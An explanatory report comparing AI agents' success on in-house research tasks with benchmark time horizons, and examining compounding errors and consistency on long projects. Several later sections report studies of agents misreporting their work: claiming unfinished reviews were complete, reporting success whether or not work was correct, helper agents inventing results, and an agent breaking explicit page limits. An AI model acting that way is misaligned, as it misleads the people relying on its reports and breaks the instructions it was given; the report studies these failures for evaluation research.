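OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Its September data show notable growth between January and August in technical help and monitoring, the kinds of work agents do best. Part of the improvement since March may therefore come from easier requests, but probably not all of it. Success rates differ by 54 percentage points between the best and worst kinds of work, so such a shift could explain the whole 23-point rise only if about 43% of all two-to-four-hour tasks had moved from the worst kind to the best.

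### When a person steps in

OpenAI also found that researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months before the September report. The September success rates therefore include a lot of work that agents did with help.

The November rates seem to use a stricter definition. OpenAI says they count work that agents complete on their own, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* takes this to mean without human intervention. If that is right, and if people still helped with half of the successes in October, agents and researchers together succeeded on about 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, twice the published 35%.

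OpenAI uses the looser meaning when it says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could meet that definition and still fail most six-hour tasks when nobody corrects it along the way.

### Naam's argument

Technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these records undermine forecasts that extrapolate benchmark trends. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

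Naam compares the in-house figures with predictions based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general score for AI models. Among the models that METR has measured, five more points on the index go with roughly a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so Naam can use the index to predict the horizon of a model that METR hasn't tested. The prediction for OpenAI is about nine hours, 33 times the in-house figure, and the one for Google is about six hours, 41 times the in-house figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

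Like Witkin, Naam blames benchmarks' reliance on tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, makes a similar point about workplaces, where goals change as people work and colleagues may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's chart against a critic who had pointed to METR's chart and similar measures as signs that very powerful AI is close.

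### Checking the nine and sixteen minutes

OpenAI's November rates allow a rough check. A straight line in log-odds through the two October rates reaches 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, which matches Naam's figure.

The exact match is partly luck. Naam had already raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so the unadjusted figure is lower than 16 minutes. The match also depends on extrapolating the line from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. With the three-point errors described above, the line would reach 80% somewhere between 40 seconds and 40 minutes, which is still far below nine hours.

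The nine minutes at Google is Naam's estimate from a chart that covers only one period. Other evidence from the company fits a low figure. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report for its flagship model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and concludes that humans remain involved even where agents have taken over parts of the work. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), another iXBT article, gives some of the underlying numbers. Staff fully delegated 11.9% of pull requests (proposed code changes) to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April, and people still had to edit about 88% of changes. Some edits may be trivial, so these shares can't be turned into success rates, but they make it unlikely that agents reliably finish six-hour tasks alone.

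The nine-hour benchmark figure is also uncertain, because it comes from an index and not from a test of the model on long tasks. METR's November measurements are more direct. They reach a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, which suggests an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours. That is 17 to 25 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. At the 50% level the gap is smaller, since 27 hours is about 12 times 2.2 hours.

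### What could narrow the gap

Several differences between in-house records and benchmarks could explain part of the gap. The table applies each of them separately to OpenAI's October rates.

| Assumption | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published rates, no correction | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| One request in ten was impossible | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
| One request in five was impossible | 4 hours | 44 minutes |
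| The classifier misjudged 10% of successes and 10% of failures | 2.2 hours | 26 minutes |
| Successes with human help count, and are half of the total in both bands | 8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| The hours are an insider's, and a newcomer needs 5 to 18 times as long | 11 to 40 hours | 1.4 to 4.9 hours |

#### Insiders and newcomers

The largest correction depends on whose hours the classifier estimates. METR's scale uses a newcomer's time, which was roughly 5 to 18 times an insider's in the small comparison by Kwa and colleagues. OpenAI researchers are usually insiders, so if the classifier estimates their time, a task it rates at 16 minutes could be one and a half to five hours long on METR's scale.

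Naam replies that this difference is at most about tenfold, far less than the gap of 33 or 41 times. But a tenfold correction would leave a gap of only three or four times, and it would remove almost all of the gap at the 50% level when measured against METR's own November horizons.

Outsiders can't tell how much of this correction to apply, because OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take. That human could be the researcher, an average engineer or someone in between. Language models also misjudge how long work takes. If the classifier's estimates were consistently three times too high or too low, every horizon in the table would be off by the same factor.

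#### Help along the way

Counting assisted work as successful makes almost as large a difference, and it is harder to defend, because METR's agents get no help after their initial instructions. Those instructions are detailed, though, whereas a researcher may type one line, look at the first result and then explain what they really wanted. That explanation counts as an intervention, even though a METR task would have included the information from the start. Other interventions correct an agent's mistakes, such as telling it that it has been editing the wrong file for an hour. A fair comparison would count tasks with the first kind of help but not those with the second, so the 80% horizon would fall between 16 minutes and four and a half hours. The upper figure is probably too high, because it assumes that help was as common on shorter tasks as on longer ones, whereas OpenAI found that agents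 need more steering as tasks get more complex.

#### Impossible requests and wrong verdicts

Some requests are impossible for anyone, because the data doesn't exist or the idea can't work. These failures matter most at the 80% level. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's 16-minute figure already allows for this, so correcting it again would be wrong.

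Random classifier errors flatten the curve, as rating errors do in the office study. If one verdict in ten were wrong, the true October slope would be about −2.0 instead of −1.5. Errors that mostly favor the AI are more worrying. TechRadar mentions that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people substantial effort to fix. If the classifier accepts some of that work, the true success rates are lower and the gap is wider than Naam calculates.

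#### Choosing what to delegate

Staff decide which tasks to give to agents, and a researcher who expects an agent to fail at a six-hour task will probably do it without one. The records would then overstate how well agents would do on all of the company's research, especially on long tasks, and a representative sample would show a larger gap between short and long tasks. Researchers may also do easy ten-minute tasks themselves and give agents the ones they have already struggled with, in which case the records would understate how well agents do on short tasks. There are no figures on the size of either effect.

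### Whether the gap is growing

If the gap is constant, in-house work would reach today's benchmark level only about a year and a half after the benchmarks did, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings and METR's latest estimate is one doubling every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that their long-run forecast would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten. Naam accepts that exponential growth can quickly make up even a hundredfold gap, but argues that growth is also slower in practice. According to Naam, the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

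The rates from March and October support this at the 80% level but not at the 50% level. By the same straight-line method, the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. At that pace, it would take a year and a half to double. The 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months.

Changes in the log-odds of success are easier to compare because they don't depend on extrapolating the line. Over those seven months, the log-odds rose by 1.0 on two-to-four-hour tasks and by 1.3 on four-to-eight-hour tasks. On METR's tasks, a doubling every 3.6 months with a slope of −2.0 would raise them by about 1.2. Agents therefore seem to have improved about as fast on OpenAI's longer tasks as on METR's, though a shift toward easier requests may have helped.

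The 80% horizon may be growing slowly because there is a ceiling on success. If 15% of requests fail because of vague instructions or broken tools, even a perfect agent can't exceed 85%. Better models would then raise success mainly on longer tasks, where success rates are further below the ceiling, and the 80% horizon would hardly move. This is only a guess, but it would fit both results. If so, better instructions and tools could lengthen the 80% horizon at OpenAI without any improvement in the models.

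### Real work in a single field

In the office study, models wrote a page or so about work that might take a person a week. In these records, OpenAI's agents edit the real code and run the real experiments, so a longer task requires more work from them. Success falls far more steeply with task length here, which suggests that the office curve was so flat partly because the answers were short.

Nearly all of these records involve software or machine learning, though, which METR already tests, so a steep fall in success with length at OpenAI is weak evidence of what happens in interior design or video editing. The Remote Labor Index, which covers a mixture of 23 trades, also requires complete, usable files, and success there did not change with project length.

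The mix of tasks could also make OpenAI's curve steeper than length alone would. Longer tasks may include more code for serving systems, where agents succeed a quarter of the time, and shorter tasks may include more technical questions, where they succeed nearly three quarters of the time. Success rates by length for each kind of task would show whether this is happening, and OpenAI's classifier already records both length and kind.

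## Do errors compound over a long project?

Success falls steeply with length on METR's software tasks and in OpenAI's own research, but hardly at all on freelance projects and short written answers to office tasks. The usual explanation for a steep fall is that errors compound. Longer work has more steps, and if every step has to go right, each one lowers the chance of overall success. A full explanation also has to cover the long work where this doesn't seem to happen.

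### Multiplying the chances

Suppose an agent gets a 30-hour project made up of ten three-hour pieces and does each piece correctly 80% of the time. If the project succeeds only when all ten pieces are correct, the agent's chance of success is 0.8^10, or 11%. An agent that gets 95% of the pieces right would still finish only 60% of such projects without a fault.

Repairing errors greatly improves a project's chance of success. A checker that finds and fixes half of the faulty pieces has the same effect as halving the number of errors made. It raises each piece's chance of being correct to 90% and the project's chance of success to 35%. If the checker fixes nine in ten faulty pieces, the project succeeds 82% of the time.

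Multiplying the success rates of a project's pieces gives its overall chance of success only if the client needs every piece to be right, success on one piece is unrelated to success on the next, and mistakes stay in the work. Real projects often don't meet these conditions. Someone who labels 500 photographs with 99% accuracy has less than a 1% chance of getting them all right, but most clients would accept five wrong labels. An agent with an 80% chance of producing one good bathroom design may have close to an 80% chance of producing three, rather than the 51% that multiplication gives, because an agent that can produce one can probably produce the others. And an agent that notices a tracing is out of scale can redo it before drawing the wiring.

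### A constant error rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the multiplication argument into a curve. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute that the task would take a person. Let q be the chance of getting through one human hour of work without such a mistake. The chance of getting through t hours is then q^t. At the 50% time horizon h, that chance is one half, so q^h = 1/2 and:

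chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent's chance of success halves with each added stretch of work as long as its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 70% becomes 49%. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

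A 16-hour horizon means about a 4% chance of a fatal mistake per human hour. The table compares Ord's curve with the logistic predictions for the same horizon. The last column uses a Weibull curve, which replaces t/h in the formula with (t/h)^k so that the error rate can change during a task. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on.

| Human completion time | Constant error rate | Logistic, slope −2.3 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
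|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| 7 hours | 74% | 70% | 66% |
| 29 hours | 28% | 36% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 1% | 14% | 12% |

METR's data fit the logistic curve better than a constant error rate. A constant rate makes the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a quarter and a sixth as long. Ord originally judged that the two curves fitted about equally well and preferred the constant rate because it was simpler. He gave it up in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis of METR's data gave values of k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6.

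The logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but their estimates are almost the same for paid work of 7 to 100 hours. They differ far more at high reliability, where the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The constant-rate model's estimates are very different only for the longest projects, and METR has no 100-hour tasks to test them on.

Ord's formula also converts longer horizons into lower error rates. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes corresponds to a 26% chance of a fatal mistake per human hour, and METR's recent figure of 27 hours corresponds to 2.5%. This progress is evidence against the estimate in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) that the growth of horizons had passed its turning point in June 2025.

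### Falling error rates or a mixture of tasks

A curve fitted to many different tasks can't show that an agent's error rate falls as it works. If it did fall, long projects would be safer than the multiplication argument implies, because an agent that got through the first day would be less likely to fail on the second.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 64 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours. Within each task, the error rate stays constant. The agent would succeed on about 45% of 16-hour tasks and 25% of 64-hour tasks. A single constant error rate that gave 45% at 16 hours would give only 4% at 64 hours. The error rate seems to fall as tasks get longer because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

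Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that if a logistic curve has a slope shallower than −2.3, the error rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. At exactly −2.3 the rate cannot be falling, and at any steeper slope it must be rising. These results assume that difficulty varies among tasks in the same way at every length.

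Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's error rate rises during the task. For example, the agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of −2.3 could attempt each 16-hour task twice. If its error rate is constant within a task, two runs carry the same risk as one run on a task twice as long, so both runs should succeed 33% of the time. If the rate rises during a task, doubling the length more than doubles the risk, so both runs should succeed more than 33% of the time.

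METR's agents had the same outcome in every run for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the outcomes were independent. Zhao's analysis suggests that error rates rise within a task for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the main method suggests the same for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none when Zhao uses only the tasks that METR timed people on. No model in either set shows clear evidence of a falling rate.

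Another possible explanation for Zhao's result is that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. METR has never tested the same task at several lengths, so its data can't separate difficulty from length. The slow decline that Ord saw is therefore no evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

People succeeded on about half of METR's tasks at 1.5 hours. With a constant error rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. However, the figures also combine stronger and weaker people, which would flatten the curve just as mixing easy and hard tasks would.

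### How many steps depend on each other

Mertens and colleagues, who found the gentle slope in office work, propose a formula that could produce both steep and flat curves. In their account, a task contains some number of dependent steps that the agent must complete without a fatal mistake. This number grows with human completion time:

number of dependent steps = N₀ × (hours)^γ

Here N₀ is the number of dependent steps in a one-hour task, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly that number grows with task length. A task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps if γ is 1, and the same number if γ is 0.

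How far an agent gets before its first fatal mistake varies from one attempt to the next, and σ (sigma) measures that variation on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The agent succeeds when it gets at least as far as the task requires. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, the success–duration curve is logistic too, with a simple slope:

slope per tenfold = −γ / σ

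A steep slope means that longer tasks have many more dependent steps, or that the agent gets about equally far before its first fatal mistake on each attempt. If γ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the slope is −2.0, the same as on METR's software tasks. The distance to the first fatal mistake would then vary by a factor of about 12 across the middle half of the agent's attempts.

Keeping that variation and fitting the office slope of −0.27 gives a γ of about 0.14, so an office task that takes ten times as long would have only about 36% more dependent steps. This is consistent with open-ended office work, where one weak paragraph doesn't necessarily ruin an answer.

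A large σ also flattens the curve. If the number of dependent steps grew in proportion to hours, a slope of −0.27 would require a σ of 3.7, which means the middle half of attempts would vary by a factor of more than 100 million. A single kind of work is unlikely to vary that much. A mixture of trades comes closer to that spread, so the flat line for freelance projects doesn't rule out errors that compound within each trade.

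Mertens and colleagues call this one plausible basis for their curve and say their empirical results don't depend on it. They didn't count the steps in any task. They attribute the differences in slope between job families to how strongly the steps depend on each other, but the slope gives only the ratio of γ to σ, so a difference in either could produce the same slope.

### Putting the same pieces in a chain

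Researchers can test the multiplication argument by measuring an agent's success rate on separate tasks, then chaining those tasks together and comparing the success rate on the chain with the product of the separate rates. Two such experiments gave opposite results.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated problems with web services, such as an expired login that stops a nightly data transfer. Each problem appeared both as a separate task and as part of a chain of up to 20 linked subtasks. The models solved 92.9% of the separate tasks. Multiplying each model's success rates on the separate tasks predicted 41.4% success on the 20-part chains, but the models completed 74.4%. The 74.4% figure excludes chains from two simulated worlds that no model completed at full length. With those worlds included, GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of its chains, although its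 average on separate tasks predicted about 35%.

Part of the difference comes from the grading. A chain passes if the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on are right, so agents could skip some of the work. In successful runs on 20-part chains, agents typically made only 14 tool calls. The other likely reason is that failures cluster, since a model that can handle the early problems in one simulated world can usually handle the later ones. Of the 219 failed runs, 169 completed all the required operations and failed only on the final answer, and 167 of those came from two worlds. A constant risk at every step would have spread the failures much more evenly across worlds.

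*R-HORIZON* (2025) reports the opposite result for mathematics. In its tests, competition problems were linked so that a number in each depended on the previous answer, and a chain counted as correct only if every answer was. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from a 2025 competition but only 24.6% of five-problem chains. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. Qwen3-235B-Thinking fell from 92.3% to 29.2% on the same competition, where independent errors would give 67%. On the previous year's problems, it fell only from 93.7% to 69.2%, close to the 72% expected from independent errors.

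The models often stopped before answering all the problems, and they tended to check only their reasoning on the current problem, so they missed earlier mistakes. The difference between the two experiments fits the conditions of the multiplication argument. In APIFlow-Bench, the services returned truthful error messages and the grader ignored some of the intermediate work. In the chains of math problems, the model got no sign that an answer was wrong, and every answer counted.

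### Does the error rate stay the same?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured errors one step at a time on a task that was difficult only because it was long. Each model had a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Models that answered without reasoning first were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on each turn also declined as the conversation got longer. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more totals were wrong, the more new mistakes the models made at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the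 right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Larger models did better in long conversations, but earlier errors still led them to make new ones.

Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier totals were wrong as when they were right. Current agents nearly always use reasoning models, so they may now be much less likely to copy their own mistakes in paid work.

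Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could add up in a single request with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If p is the accuracy of each step, the number of steps that a model completes with success rate s is:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

By this formula, GPT-5 makes about one mistake in 9,800 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 one in 1,900 and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. All three are more than 99.8% accurate on a single step, so a test of single steps would show little difference between them, but GPT-5 can work 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake, which the rest of the experiment shows isn't always true. Looking up numbers is also much simpler than most paid work, where a person has to decide what the next step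 should be.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested something closer to office work. The researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers and music scores, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference is damage. Each edit took place in a new session, and the model saw only the current version of the documents. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, the researchers compared the result with the original.

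| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Score if every pair did the same damage as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

The damage grew with every round, but more slowly than constant compounding would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.8% of the score in the first pair of edits and about 1.7% per pair in the last five. The average may flatten because it combines documents that models handle almost perfectly, such as Python code, with others that they damage quickly, as happens when easy and hard tasks are mixed. Some edits also repeated, and repeating an edit may do little new damage to a document that is already broken. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that the models became more careful.

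None of the 19 models' average scores rose from one round to the next. The models never saw the original again, so they couldn't detect what they had lost. Giving four of them basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code didn't help. GPT-5.4's final score was 71.5% without the tools and 68.3% with them.

### Noticing and undoing mistakes

Agents can recover from mistakes when they get clear feedback. Kwa and colleagues compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. The models still struggled when the environment gave little feedback or when they had to look for information themselves.

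Business software can give an agent feedback on some kinds of mistakes but not others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that did a company's administrative tasks by writing code. A wrong field name caused an error message, so the agent could fix it, but a bad business decision usually caused no message. In one case, the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge, and the code that applied it ran without errors. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its work was correct.

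A mistake of this kind does more damage the earlier it happens. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives examples such as a missing filter in a database query or a wrong ID, which later steps reuse as if it were correct. The finished work can then be internally consistent but wrong. As the work grows more complex, agents tend to fix visible symptoms instead of rechecking their original assumptions.

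*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. Claude read each full transcript and looked for the earliest mistake that led to the failure, which typically happened 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the transcript contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

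Wang and colleagues give an example in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These figures come from failed runs, so they can't show how often agents recover from mistakes. A run in which an agent caught its mistake in time would usually succeed and be left out of the sample. *ReflectPO* (2026) includes successful runs in its test of Qwen3-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters. The model made at least one explicit error in 79% of runs on one set of multi-step tasks and in 96% on another. It later corrected 18.7% of its faulty steps and fixed every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any. In the example of ten three-hour pieces, repairing 18.7% of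 the errors would raise the chance of a sound project only from 11% to 17%. Frontier agents probably do better, but the test didn't include any.

Agents also misjudge how well their work is going. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents built on GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 35%, 27% and 22% of tasks, and all of them overestimated their chances. In one example, the estimated chance of success was 72% before any code existed and rose to 78% halfway through. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a much longer run in which an agent was trying to improve a machine-learning method. The agent kept adjusting a method that had never worked, and after more than 7,000 messages it wrote that its pipeline was in a strong state, when its average score was about 17 and the baseline it had to beat was 3,395.

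An agent's final report can also hide the problem from the client. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) covers reviews that agents left unfinished. In 52.8% of them the agent claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that the review was unfinished.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge could have caught most of the failures they studied by reading the evidence that the agents ignored. The judge would have to be less optimistic than the agents, and in the overconfidence experiment even agents told to look for faults in finished work rated it too highly. The assumption that a checker repairs half of all errors is therefore hard to meet in work such as the bathroom commission, where a tracing at the wrong scale causes no error message and every later drawing repeats the mistake.

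## Can agents keep a long project consistent and complete?

Coherence means that the parts of a long piece of work agree with each other, with the brief and with earlier decisions. In the bathroom commission, for example, an agent can draw every plan well and still deliver a package that the client can't use. If the rendered picture shows the toilet under the window and the installation plan puts it beside the door, nobody would find the fault by looking at either file alone.

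Contradictions become more likely as a project gains files. Any two files can disagree, and n files form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 files make 3 pairs and the 25 files of the bathroom commission make 300. Designers avoid checking most of these pairs by building one 3D model and producing every view from it, so a wall moved in the model moves in every picture. Longer projects usually have more files, but not always. A forty-hour illustration may be a single file, while two advertisements meant to match might take only an afternoon and still clash.

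### Why freelance projects failed in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the written explanations from about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents into four kinds of failure. The examples in the table come from their paper and Scale AI's summary of it.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, missing source files |
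| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files, unusable formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house whose appearance changes between 3D views |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable could have several problems. Inconsistency is the rarest problem, but its true share is probably higher. Evaluators could stop at the first flaw that made the work unusable, so someone who found an empty file may never have compared the others. They also needed at least two files that opened to spot a contradiction.

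No run reached the $30 limit per project, so agents didn't leave work unfinished for lack of money. Some agents had Google's Veo 3 video generator, which made clips of about eight seconds. The agent that produced the very short video may have generated only one clip, when an eight-minute video would have needed sixty. The one-hour session limit on the computer-use agent may have cut off some other projects.

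Mazeika and colleagues did not break these figures down by project length, so it is unknown whether agents left long projects unfinished, or made them inconsistent, more often than short ones. The later finding that success doesn't fall with length doesn't answer this question. Short projects could fail because the agent lacks a necessary skill, such as transcribing music, while long ones fail at the same rate because the pieces don't fit together. In that case, better planning would help only with the long projects.

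The researchers could check whether inconsistencies are more common in longer projects, since they have hours for most projects. About 59 of the 400 evaluations involved inconsistencies. Comparing the shorter and longer halves would detect a difference of about 11 percentage points four times out of five, but would probably miss a smaller one.

### The same projects in 2026

Newer models have attempted the same projects, and their failures are less crude. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring, with the emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. The Center for AI Safety found Claude Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier models, but unprofessional on closer inspection, because one small part, the prongs that hold the stone, had a rounded, low-effort design.

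The brief asked for pictures of a bathroom and the 3D file behind them. GPT-5.5 made its pictures with an image generator, so a client who opened the 3D model to move the basin would find a different room from the one pictured.

Fable 5 did better on this project, producing a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model. On a 60-second advertisement for a tree-care company, newer AI models matched the animation to the voiceover more smoothly. But the Center judged none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it displayed acceptable as finished work.

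The Center has not published a new breakdown of failures. As agents produce fewer empty files and childish drawings, contradictions between files may account for more of the remaining failures. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article on the November results, supports this by describing the hardest remaining projects as those with many files that have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. But it gives no figures, and its examples closely resemble the 2025 ones, so they may not describe the newest models.

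Outside the index, agents' work still often falls short of what an employer would accept. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do, and none met the standard for employees.

### A second agent in the role of the client

In its 2026 runs, the Center paired the worker agent that produced the files with the critic agent described earlier. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and checked them against the brief, and the worker revised the files until the critic had no more objections or the budget ran out. The Center added the critic because worker agents tend to rate their own output too highly and rarely check it for faults.

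The Center says this worker–critic loop helps agents turn a larger budget into better work, but it doesn't report how much the loop improves results. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4.17% of projects in an earlier set-up, half of Opus 4.8's rate with the loop, but the model, software and budget also changed between those runs. A fair test would run one model with and without a critic at the same total cost, because the critic spends money the worker could have used.

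A critic may miss many faults. The Center's overgenerous automated judge, which also inspected files in real applications, accepted at least 28 of GPT-5.5's projects that people had rejected. Faults may be even harder for the critic to see, because it checks the work against the brief, while the judge could compare it with the freelancer's version. GPT-5.5's bathroom presumably went through the loop too, so either the critic missed the mismatch or the worker never fixed it. Even a critic that misses many faults can be useful if the worker repairs the ones it finds.

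### Six days on one research question

Agents don't always make good use of criticism, even when it is accurate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models take on. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given unfamiliar data.

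Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, graphics processors and access to the web, and its goal was a publishable paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, debugged rented machines and compiled complete papers. They also kept their results consistent. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

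They did much worse at keeping to a plan. The agent working on personas set aside 42 hours to explore several methods but settled on one after five hours, when early results looked good. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist and never looked for a new approach, although more than 100 hours remained.

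AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the expert graders, said that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

The agents also broke explicit instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool available, but only one agent used it.

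The study covers two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, gave similar results on the question about tables. Like Opus 4.8, it ran experiments that were too small and produced a draft with badly formatted figures and no appendices. However, it found a real dataset to test on, while Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data. Neither model is the strongest available now, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

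### Rebuilding a program and extending one

Agents can keep much longer projects consistent and complete when they have an exact target. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, has agents rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or roughly 80 to 680 working hours. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rare case in a command for editing dates, so they don't count as strictly solved.

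The agent can run the original program repeatedly and compare the outputs. It also has the documentation and a tool that runs its code against some of the tests. According to Epoch AI, an average of 34% of the tests are hidden, which stops agents from just memorizing the right outputs. If two parts of the new program contradict each other, a test will often fail and show the agent where to look, whereas a set of bathroom drawings has no comparable checks.

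MirrorCode is still difficult. Opus 4.7 led in June 2026 with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on the most complex programs. Models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed on others that did. It can't rule out that memorization had some effect.

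Agents do much worse when the target changes as they work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. The agent doesn't know what later stages will require, and it has to extend its own earlier code. An agent that spread Python-specific rules throughout the program in the first stage has to rewrite much of it in the second.

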